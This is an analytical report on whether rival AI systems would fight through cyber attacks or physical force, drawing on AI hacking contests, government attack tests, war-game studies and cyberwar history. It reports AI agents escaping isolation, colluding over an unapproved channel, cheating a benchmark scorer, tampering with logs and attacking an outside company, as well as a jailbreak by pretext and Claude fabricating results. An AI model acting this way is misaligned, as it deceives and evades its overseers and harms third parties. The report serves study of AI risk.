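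Core War also offers a test of how much it helps to see an opponent's code. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had language models compete over 15 rounds, revising their programs between rounds. In one Core War experiment, each model could read the code its opponent had used in the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99.3 per cent of rounds, and its share of wins fell by 1.8 percentage points compared with the usual rules. GPT-5 looked in only 12.8 per cent of rounds, and its share rose by 7.8 points. These models are no longer the best available, and none of those tested could beat every human-written program. Access to a rival's code clearly isn't enough by itself, though a stronger system might make much better use of it.

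Yang and colleagues also ran Core War with six players. The winner changed from one round to the next 48.4 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent with two players, and tournament winners took an average of 28.6 per cent of the points, down from 78 per cent. The writer A. Nobody expects a world of several AGIs to shrink quickly to one, but adding players to this game made it harder for any of them to dominate. However, every program returned for the next round, and a deleted AGI would not.

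### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 DARPA held what it called the first hacking tournament in which only machines competed. It wanted to test whether a machine could find and repair flaws in software it had not been given before. More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas. Each team's computer stood on a stage with no connection to the outside world, and its builders could only watch.

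The final lasted 96 rounds. The organisers gave the machines new, flawed programs, and each machine had minutes to patch its own copies and to prove, by attacking, that its opponents' copies were still vulnerable. Communications of the ACM reports that the score combined attack, defence and availability (whether the programs kept working), with availability acting as a multiplier. A machine could therefore lose points by defending itself too heavily. MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon Bot Battle Shows How Computers Can Fix Their Own Flaws* reports that one patch by a machine called Rubeus worked but used so much computing power that it impaired other programs.

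The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042 points, about 3 per cent more than the runner-up. David Brumley, whose company built it, describes the day in IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*. His team had programmed Mayhem to hold back some patches until they were needed, since a patch can slow a program down. After round 40 Mayhem crashed and stopped submitting anything, and the organisers refused to restart it. It still won because it had already built up a large lead.

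A crash halfway through the Cyber Grand Challenge might have been fatal in a real war. Machines in the contest scored points for exposing flaws in each other's software, and the scoring didn't reward destroying an opponent. The contest is good evidence that machines could attack and defend software without human help as early as 2016, but it doesn't show that one could destroy another in a single attack.

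Mayhem then entered the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, against some of the best human hackers. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, told DARPA (2016) that any finish other than last place would be shocking. Mayhem was briefly ahead of some human teams but finished last of 15. Machines have improved a great deal since. At a 2026 contest covered in Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 finishers used AI agents, though humans still had the best all-round result.

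Language models have now both attacked and defended in this kind of game. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between teams of Claude Sonnet 4 agents. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's identical machine. Twelve matches were draws, usually because neither side captured anything. Only one of the 46 teams gained full control of its opponent's machine.

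Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3 per cent of cases, while attackers broke in 28.3 per cent of the time. But the defenders' success rate falls to 23.9 per cent if the machine's services must also stay fully available, and to 15.2 per cent if the attacker must never get in as well. Neither of these lower rates differs significantly from the attackers' rate. An AI system under attack would probably face one of these stricter tests, because it would have to keep running while it repaired itself.

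The firm that makes the agent software helped to run this study, and the defenders started with administrator passwords while the attackers had only an address. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also reports many ties in 20-minute matches. Its makers' own model tied with GPT-5 on 40 per cent of the machines and with Claude Sonnet 4 on half of them. None of these agents could spend months secretly studying a target, as A. Nobody's attacker would. The ties are therefore stronger evidence against a quick victory between evenly matched systems than against a well-prepared surprise attack.

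## How have AI agents behaved in real cyber operations and simulated wars?

The matches in which AI agents attacked each other's machines lasted 15 or 20 minutes and often ended in draws. Taking over an organisation's whole network takes much longer, because an intruder has to work from one machine to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to see whether AI agents could take it over.

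### A 32-step attack

The test, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish it. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

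The three full runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly better than Opus 4.6. Small errors matter a lot in an attack this long. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at about 96 per cent of steps would finish 30 per cent of the time, while one that succeeded at 99 per cent would finish 72 per cent of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because real agents can retry a failed step, but they suggest that a modest gain in reliability could produce many more complete attacks.

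TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports a later test by AISI and its American counterpart. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between one success and three could easily be luck. Moonshot later released the model's weights, so other people can run it on their own machines, where the company can't monitor its use.

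These results are weak evidence of how AI agents would perform against a defended network. Bowley (2026) points out in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that Mythos Preview started inside the network it attacked, which had no security monitoring or defensive tools. It also had explicit instructions, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A rival AI system would presumably watch its own network and react.

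But Computing also reports that the model did better when AISI gave it more computing resources. If that holds outside the test, a system with more chips would be a better attacker as well as a more valuable target. Its rivals would then have another reason to treat its new data centres as a threat.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Some AI agents have already attacked real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025, in which attackers used Claude to try to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which got around Claude's safety training by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

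Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the operation by itself, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary of Anthropic's report by the law firm Paul, Weiss. People still made most of the important decisions. They chose the targets, and Anthropic says they also approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen logins and the choice of what data to take. It says there were perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

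Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have logins that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. A spy can tolerate some false reports, but if an attacker is trying to destroy every copy of a rival, one false report of success could leave the rival with a working backup.

Nearly everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, so outsiders can check little of its account of how much was automated. The campaign shows that a state can have an AI system do most of the work of cyber espionage. But this was people using AI to steal from other people's networks, so it doesn't show what such a system would do against another AI system.

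### AI on the defending side

The group behind the campaign was vulnerable because its attacker ran on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could see how the group was using Claude and cut it off. An attacker could avoid this problem by running an open-weight model, but it would need its own chips.

AI can also remove the flaws that attackers rely on. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge, automated systems repaired software cheaply. Seven teams competed in the final in August 2025. Their systems used language models to search real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. Together the systems found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted.

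That leaves 27 planted flaws unrepaired, and an attacker may need only one. The defenders had the advantage of searching the source code without anyone attacking them, but anyone can read open-source code, so an attacker could run much the same search. The contest suggests that AI can make software safer if the software's owners use AI early and install the repairs, but it doesn't show who would win if both sides started searching at the same time.

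### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had tried to keep them off the internet, but they gained access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. It attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

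OpenAI invited two outside groups to investigate: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is based on six days of work at OpenAI by three researchers. OpenAI had intended about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they communicated through an unapproved shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

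The agents were trying to get a good score on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat throughout the test. They then spent days working together to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

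So AI agents have attacked an outside organisation on their own initiative, in large numbers, using cyber operations. This is weaker evidence than it looks that AI systems would choose to fight through networks, because the agents had no physical option. Their task, their score and everything between them and the score were software, and they had no drones or other machines. We can conclude that present agents will use cyber operations when those are the means available, but not which means an agent that also controlled a drone fleet would use.

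The agents also had no reason to damage anything, because they were trying to get information from Hugging Face and wrecking its servers wouldn't have helped. This fits the argument that AI systems would avoid destroying what they are trying to get, but human hackers looking for information would also have had no reason to wreck the servers.

The agents also cooperated rather than fighting each other. They were all taking the same test, and one agent lost nothing if another learned how to cheat. This shows that separate agents can organise themselves quickly when their aims are compatible. A test that only one agent could pass would be more informative about conflict.

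The incident also bears on whether AI systems could attack without people noticing. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so they couldn't treat the agents' records as reliable, though they could still reconstruct much of what happened. OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

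One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator helped. That explanation isn't very reassuring, because if ordinary persistence is enough to make agents attack a third party, AI systems could come into conflict without anyone building them to fight.

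### War games that include a cyber attack

Testing whether AI systems prefer cyber operations to force would require giving them both options. A few researchers have come close by having language models play national leaders in a crisis.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now several generations old. In each game, one model played all eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points (no crisis, an invasion, and a cyber attack by one country on another's military bases), for a total of 150 games. On each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a menu of 27, which included a cyber attack on critical infrastructure, a blockade, an invasion and two kinds of nuclear strike.

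The study shows how often models chose each action only in charts. Its tables put the cyber attack in a group of six "non-violent" escalations, along with things like trade restrictions and public criticism. The group's share of all actions is therefore an upper limit on the share of cyber attacks. These are the percentages for games that began with a cyber attack:

| Model | Non-violent escalation, including cyber attacks | Violent but not nuclear | Nuclear |
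|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude 2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.9 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4-Base | 12.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 |

Llama-2-Chat chose violent actions more often than the whole non-violent group, which includes cyber attacks, so it must have used physical force more often than cyber attacks in these games. This was also true in its games that began with an invasion, where the figures were 4.8 per cent for violent actions and 1.8 per cent for the non-violent group. GPT-4 avoided violence here, but we can't tell whether it launched many cyber attacks or hardly any, because its 6.3 per cent for the non-violent group would also include public criticism.

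Games that started with a cyber attack didn't clearly lead to more force. GPT-3.5 chose violent actions 2.0 per cent of the time in games that began without a crisis and 1.0 per cent in those that began with a cyber attack, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against the fear that cyber conflict between AI systems would quickly turn physical, though each game lasted only two simulated weeks.

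The rules also gave the models little to gain from a cyber attack. A successful invasion moved four points of territory from the victim to the attacker, while a cyber attack moved none. Invading lowered the attacker's military capacity by three points and its international reputation by eight, whereas a cyber attack lowered its reputation by one. The models never saw these numbers, but the menu listed territorial expansion as a possible result of invasion and mentioned no gain from a cyber attack. A country had to use force to take land, as in the real world, but the results partly reflect what Rivera and colleagues assumed each weapon could achieve.

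### War games that leave it out

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a longer list of possible actions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and included sanctions, border raids and general mobilisation.

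None of the 30 options was a cyber operation, so the only ways for a model to hurt its opponent without physical force were diplomatic and economic pressure. Payne's results therefore can't show whether the models would have chosen cyberattacks instead.

The games do show a great deal of escalation. At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both did so in 95 per cent of games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports the second figure, which refers to signalling rather than use. Use was also common. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a player's action with a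 more extreme one to represent an accident.

Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest option any model chose was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

Some of Payne's findings bear on bargaining between AI systems, whatever weapons they use. Claude did what it had announced about 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 about 75 per cent and Gemini only about 50 per cent. Claude was mostly reliable when the stakes were low, but often went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down, and conflicts sped up when both sides found each other credible. This gives some support to Clifton's worry that systems whose threats are more credible might carry out more of them.

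Newer studies don't fill the gap. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students who had the same briefings and choices in four crisis exercises, on topics such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. They mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, which is very different from what Payne found. The study sorts actions into economic, security and political ones, so it has no separate results for cyber operations.

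*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) puts a model through nine rounds of escalation that the researchers wrote in advance, then asks it for a single decision. The options range from doing nothing to a nuclear launch, with conventional operations in the middle. The study measures whether the model launches, not how it chooses between cyber and physical means. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is also about nuclear decisions, with scenarios on escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. Wolfe's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) examines whether an AI system could play a convincing opponent in a NATO exercise about the Arctic.

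### How much the games can show

The results of a war game reflect both the model and its instructions. In one of Payne's scenarios, each side is told that its enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". This is the scenario in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it may have done out of recklessness or because it believed what it was told.

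Deadlines also had a large effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 lost every time and used nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of them. With a deadline, it won three quarters of its games and used nuclear weapons in every game. Judged only on the games without deadlines, it would have seemed passive. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

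Under the scoring in Payne's game, the side that escalates further in a turn generally gains territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A player that concedes while its opponent presses on will therefore lose ground. Payne finds it alarming that no model ever conceded anything, and suggests that training or a fear of looking weak might explain it. The scoring could explain some of it too. Claude won all its open-ended games by escalating steadily and stopping short of all-out war, a sensible strategy under these rules that could be disastrous for a real country.

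Rivera and colleagues varied the instructions in seven ways, such as removing the record of past actions or telling the models that it was only a simulation, and mostly found no significant differences. The clearest exception was GPT-3.5, which chose far fewer severe actions when the researchers gave the countries no goals. So some of the aggression in that study came from the goals people had written.

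Language models also learn from human writing, so what they write in a crisis may reflect books and films more than any assessment of the situation. GPT-4-Base, which hadn't had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, once gave the opening text of *Star Wars* as its private reasoning before it chose a defence agreement and peace talks. This influence is less obvious in modern models, but they were trained on the same film scripts and on a large literature about how nations escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggest that this literature may bias models towards escalation because it covers de-escalation much less, but they haven't tested the idea.

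Payne replies to this kind of objection that his three models had the same Cold War briefings but behaved very differently, so the briefings can't have determined the outcome. That seems right, but all three could still be drawing on human ideas about what leaders do with armies and missiles. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, also criticize the alarm over such experiments. Payne himself doesn't claim that models are about to control nuclear weapons. He told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", and that he is more concerned about models that advise human strategists.

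The players' roles matter more than any of this to the question of whether AI systems would fight by cyber or physical means. In Rivera's and Payne's games the models play governments, which care about land, allies and prestige. No player has weights to protect or needs a data centre to stay running. A more useful game would give two AI systems a limited supply of chips to fight over, let them attack through networks or with drones, and vary how much of the hardware each kind of attack destroyed. It would be evidence of a real preference for cyber operations if the players still chose them when drones were cheap and did little damage to the chips, while a switch to drones would mean the choice had depended mostly on price and damage.

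## Have cyber operations replaced physical force in past wars?

Rivera and colleagues designed their war games so that an invasion could win territory but a cyber attack could not. Strategists have argued for more than thirty years about whether this is true of real wars.

In *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993), the American strategists John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt predicted that information, rather than the size or mobility of armies, would decide wars. They meant understanding the battlefield better than the enemy does, which is much broader than hacking. Later writers applied the word "cyberwar" to attacks through networks and warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Thomas Rid replied in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that an act of war has to be violent, serve some further end and have a political purpose, and that no known cyber attack had met all three conditions. He classed such attacks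 as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

Rid's argument is partly about what to call war. If two AI systems tried to delete each other and no person came to harm, he might not call it a war, but one of them could still lose. Gartzke instead argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that cyber operations can't conquer anything by themselves and usually can't coerce anyone either. He expects states to use them alongside physical force, not in place of it, and thinks they will mostly help countries that are already strong.

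### Hacking and fighting in Ukraine and Syria

If cyber attacks can force an enemy to back down, fighting should decrease after a burst of them. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) looked for this effect in Ukraine. They recorded 1,841 cyber attacks and 26,289 acts of physical violence by the two sides between 2013 and early 2016, counting only events that more than one source reported. Their main analysis covers the most intense fighting, from May 2014 to February 2015.

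They sorted the events into four daily series: physical attacks by each side and cyber attacks by each side. Their statistical model predicts each series from the recent past of all four, after allowing for elections, holidays and ceasefires. It can then show whether knowing about one kind of attack improves the forecast of another. In this table, the p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if there were none:

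| Does this series... | ...help predict this one? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel physical attacks | Government physical attacks | below 0.01 |
| Government physical attacks | Rebel physical attacks | below 0.01 |
| Pro-Ukrainian cyber attacks | Rebel physical attacks | 0.23 |
| Pro-rebel cyber attacks | Government physical attacks | 0.76 |
| Pro-Ukrainian cyber attacks | Pro-rebel cyber attacks | 0.35 |
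| Pro-rebel cyber attacks | Pro-Ukrainian cyber attacks | 0.95 |

Soldiers responded to the other side's physical attacks, but cyber attacks had no clear effect on the fighting, and hackers didn't respond to each other either. In forecasts 30 days ahead, the government's physical attacks explained 12 per cent of the variation in rebel violence, while cyber attacks by either side explained 2 per cent or less of the variation in either side's physical attacks. Kostyuk and Zhukov repeated the analysis for Syria's civil war, using data on 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence from 2011 to 2016, and again found almost no connection between cyber attacks and physical violence.

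Most of these attacks were minor, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stopped working. One volunteer group, the Ukrainian Cyber Forces, carried out about three quarters of the attacks in the Ukrainian data. Its leader said he regularly sent intelligence from hacked cameras to Ukraine's security service, but that the service wouldn't cooperate with him. So the Ukrainian result may mostly show that volunteers working alone don't influence battles. That explanation works less well for the Russian side, because the Kremlin had close ties to pro-Russian hackers. Some of the experts Kostyuk and Zhukov interviewed thought Russia never seriously tried to use cyber attacks for coercion, since it could already spy on Ukrainian networks and didn't want to lose that access.

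The method would also miss some kinds of success. The data include hacked cameras, and Kostyuk and Zhukov mention malware that took location data from the phones of Ukrainian artillery troops. If information like this helped gunners aim, it could have made attacks deadlier without making them more frequent. The main analysis ends ten months before the first hack of Ukraine's power grid, so it provides little evidence about rare, ambitious operations.

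### A third possibility

Comparing many pairs of countries makes it easier to see whether cyber operations replace force. If they do, a state that hacks a rival should be less likely to fight it. If states use both together, hacking and fighting should coincide. Kostyuk and Gartzke (2024), in *Fighting in Cyberspace*, tested both ideas by combining a dataset of cyber incidents between rival states with one of military disputes. Their method distinguishes between using both at the same time and one after the other.

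They found little sign of either pattern. In an earlier account of the work, *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion*, Kostyuk and Gartzke (2022) reported that rivals between 2000 and 2010 mostly used cyber and military operations independently. They gave two reasons: finding a usable flaw in a network takes so long that cyber operations are hard to coordinate with battles, and the two kinds of operation serve different purposes. Hackers can steal technology or spread propaganda, but a state that wants its neighbour's land still has to send troops.

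Kostyuk and Gartzke suggest that internet access affects cyber and physical conflict separately. As a country gets more access, it becomes more likely to launch cyber attacks and to suffer them. Meanwhile, the economic changes that come with the internet make information more valuable relative to land, so physical conflict becomes less worthwhile. They call this indirect substitution. Over the years, the country finds more to gain from hacking and less from invading, but it doesn't replace a planned invasion with a hack.

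Kostyuk and Gartzke say that their results support this theory, but the effect of internet access is hard to isolate. Countries with more access also tend to be richer and to trade more, and either could discourage war. Russia's attempt to conquer Ukraine in 2022 shows that a state with widespread internet access may still want territory badly enough to fight for it, though one case can't refute a claim about averages.

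In this theory, a rival AI system's weights and research would count as information. Data centres and power stations are more like territory, because a system that wants to keep using them has to stop others from physically taking them.

### Ukraine's power grid

Ukraine's power grid is the best place to compare cyber and physical attacks, because Russia has used both on it. On 23 December 2015 hackers cut off about 30 substations, and some 230,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the population, lost power for up to six hours. Engineers ended the blackout by switching to manual control. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), traces the operation back 19 months, to emails with malicious attachments that the hackers sent to energy company staff.

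A month before the 2015 hack, saboteurs had destroyed the power lines from mainland Ukraine to Crimea, which left most of the peninsula without electricity. Those lines could not simply be switched back on. In October 2022, Russia began attacking the grid with large numbers of missiles and drones. That November, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that more than ten million people had no power, over 40 times as many as in the hack. Engineers had to repair or replace damaged equipment, often while more missiles were on the way.

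Russia hacked the grid again in December 2016. This operation took 31 months, counting from the same starting point as the first, and cut power to part of Kyiv for 75 minutes. The hackers had designed their malware to cause lasting physical damage by disabling protective equipment, but that part failed because they entered network addresses in the wrong order. Although Russia had spent years learning to attack the grid through computers, it used explosives when it wanted to keep Ukrainians without power for a whole winter.

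### Iran's centrifuges

Stuxnet is the best example of a cyber operation that replaced physical force. It was a worm, allegedly American and Israeli, that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Kostyuk and Gartzke regard it as a substitute for Israeli air strikes. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it may have broken up to 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

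Stuxnet took about five years to develop, according to forensic evidence that Maschmeyer cites. It then spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and an antivirus firm in Belarus discovered it in June 2010. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Natanz. American bombers dropped 14 of the heaviest conventional bombs in the US arsenal in one night. The bombs and aircraft also took years to develop, but an air force can use the same aircraft and type of bomb on other targets, whereas Stuxnet's developers designed it for one kind of machine at one kind of plant.

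It is hard to say how well Stuxnet substituted for air strikes. It may have helped to postpone them for years, which would be a considerable achievement even though they eventually came. Bombing didn't settle the dispute either, since Iran was at war again in 2026. Still, the governments with the most to gain from stopping Iran's nuclear programme without bloodshed, and probably the most skill at hacking, ended up bombing it.

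### Viasat and the invasion of 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some analysts thought Moscow might launch a large cyber campaign instead of sending in its army, and others expected it to do both at once. On the first day of the invasion, 24 February 2022, a cyber attack disabled much of KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's military relied heavily on the network. The attack also knocked thousands of wind turbines in Germany offline.

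The timing makes this look like a cyber operation used alongside force, but Kostyuk and Gartzke conclude that it had little strategic effect. They conclude the same about an attack in March that cut the connectivity of Ukrtelecom, a national internet provider, to 13 per cent of its pre-war level. Ukrtelecom soon restored its service. Russia used only conventional forces to capture the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which generated more than a fifth of Ukraine's electricity. Kostyuk and Gartzke's account stops in early April 2022, and they accept that secret operations may still come to light.

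Russia also had reasons to leave Ukraine's networks alone. Its troops used them to communicate, and some navigated with Google Maps because their own maps were so poor. In a study of internet outages during the war, Kostyuk and Dainotti find that armies are more likely to cut access during fast-moving offensives. When the front is static, both sides benefit from keeping the internet on for coordination, spying or deception. Rival AI systems that depended on the same networks might also leave them running while they fought, which would keep the networks open to further cyber attacks.

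### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer explains these disappointments with what he calls the subversive trilemma. A hacker works inside a system built by someone else, who can shut the hacker out. To do harm, the hacker has to find a flaw, get in, learn how the system works and stay hidden until the attack. This makes it difficult to achieve speed, intensity and control together. Speed is how quickly an operation goes from start to effect, intensity is how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches, and control covers both the system and what happens to it.

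An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and is more likely to make a mistake. An attacker that spreads to more machines is more likely to get caught on one of them. And an attacker that wants a precise effect has to prepare for longer, or settle for fewer targets. Maschmeyer tested the theory on five Russian operations in Ukraine:

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited it |
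|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Disrupted its computers for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to 6 hours | Engineers switched to manual control |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes | The hackers mixed up network addresses |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
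| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Disrupted about 200 targets | The hackers kept it from spreading widely |

NotPetya is the strongest evidence that cyber attacks can achieve something, but it did not stop Ukraine from moving closer to the European Union, as Russia had wanted it to. The hackers broke into the update server of a popular Ukrainian accounting program and used it to send customers software that destroyed their data. Maschmeyer puts the damage at about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's GDP in 2017. The hackers apparently underestimated how far the malware would spread, and it also reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The United States responded with sanctions and later indicted six Russian officers.

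The evidence for the trilemma is suggestive but not very strong. Five operations are a small sample, and they aren't fully independent, because the same group carried out at least four of them and reused what it had learned. Maschmeyer also measures control partly by whether an operation had its intended effect and how quickly the victim recovered, so a failed operation will tend to score badly on control whatever caused the failure.

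Healey (2022) argued that Maschmeyer's low estimate of the usefulness of cyber operations ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that states can use these operations in many settings, but they tend to work less well as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If so, they may work poorly for an AI system that wants to destroy a rival, since few goals would be more important to it.

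### What capable AI could change

Some of these limits come from a shortage of skilled people. In *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is* (2026), Neslony, an American officer with more than 20 years in cyber operations, blames the trade-off on how the United States built its cyber force. He says that only a few dozen of the force's about 6,200 people can build and adapt tools during an operation, and that these few can achieve speed, control and intensity together. He thinks AI agents could take over much of the slow work, such as exploring a network and choosing tools, letting ordinary operators act within 30 minutes.

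This is one officer's experience, and outsiders can't check the secret operations behind it. But it fits the results of tests in which AI agents worked through long attacks on simulated networks. The 2015 hack suggests how much time AI might save. The hackers needed about 5 months to get from the first emails to the energy companies' control systems, and another 14 to learn how to operate them. If an AI system could learn this in a month, the whole operation would take about 6 months instead of 19. It might save some of the first 5 months too, though it would still have to wait for an employee to open an attachment.

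More skill should also prevent some mistakes. A careful AI system might have noticed that the grid equipment in Kyiv reversed network addresses, especially if it could practise on a copy. It would have more trouble predicting where malware like NotPetya would spread, because that depended on connections between thousands of companies, which nobody had fully mapped.

AI would do much less to help attackers keep their access after being discovered. In a Lawfare summary of his research, Maschmeyer notes that a victim who finds an intruder can cancel stolen logins, repair the flaw and remove the malware. The energy companies hacked in 2015 noticed the intrusion months before the blackout and did nothing, but an AI defender probably would have acted. An AI attacker could stockpile flaws unknown to the defender and use a new one each time the defender fixed the last one. It could then keep attacking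 until it ran out of flaws, as a soldier can keep firing until the ammunition runs out. But the defender could look for such flaws too, as the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did.

A better hacker would not necessarily cause longer-lasting damage either. A victim with a clean backup and working hardware can recover from a sophisticated attack in much the same way as from a crude one. The exception is a cyber-physical attack, such as the one on Iran's centrifuges, which breaks machines that the victim must then replace. AI might make these attacks easier to design, but they work only on equipment that software can push beyond its safe limits, and owners can prevent many of them with a mechanical cut-out.

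AI systems could recover less easily from a cyberattack than Ukraine's power grid did. The grid came back quickly because people could go to the substations and work the switches by hand. A data centre without human staff would have no such fallback unless it had robots that the attacker couldn't also disable.

Coercion would also remain difficult. Kostyuk and Zhukov point out that a threat works only if the victim can see the punishment coming and can avoid it by giving in. An attacker that describes its cyber weapon in advance helps the victim block it. If it hides its identity, the victim doesn't know whom to obey or whether obeying will stop the attacks. A more intelligent attacker would still face both problems. But an AI system that wanted to delete its rival wouldn't need to coerce it, so these problems would matter mainly when the attacker wanted a concession.

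Maschmeyer himself thinks cyber operations may be worth their drawbacks in a high-stakes rivalry between two nuclear-armed states that expect to fight eventually. Such states may find ordinary force too dangerous to use, so even an unreliable cyber operation could be better than the alternatives. Two AI systems that could destroy each other's data centres might be in the same position. They would then prefer cyber operations because force would be too dangerous, even if it worked better.

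### The air-power precedent

People have made similar predictions about earlier weapons. In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that bombers could fly over an enemy's army and attack the enemy's cities and industry. He expected armies to do little more than hold their ground while the bombers won the war.

Kostyuk and Zhukov compare cyber operations at the time they wrote to aircraft in the First World War, which armies used mainly to watch the enemy. They note that aircraft became devastating about 25 years later. A statistician in 1916 might have found that air raids had no effect on ground battles, but that finding would have been a poor guide to 1941. The data from Ukraine and Syria end in 2016, long before AI agents could carry out an attack by themselves, so they don't rule out a similar change in cyber operations.

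Douhet correctly predicted that bombers would become terribly destructive, but they did not make ground invasions unnecessary, as he had expected. Bombing ruined German cities, yet Allied armies still had to fight their way across Germany. Japan came closer to his prediction, because it surrendered before anyone invaded its main islands. But by then it had also lost most of its navy, been blockaded and been attacked by the Soviet Union, so historians still disagree about how much the bombing, including the two atomic bombs, contributed to its surrender.

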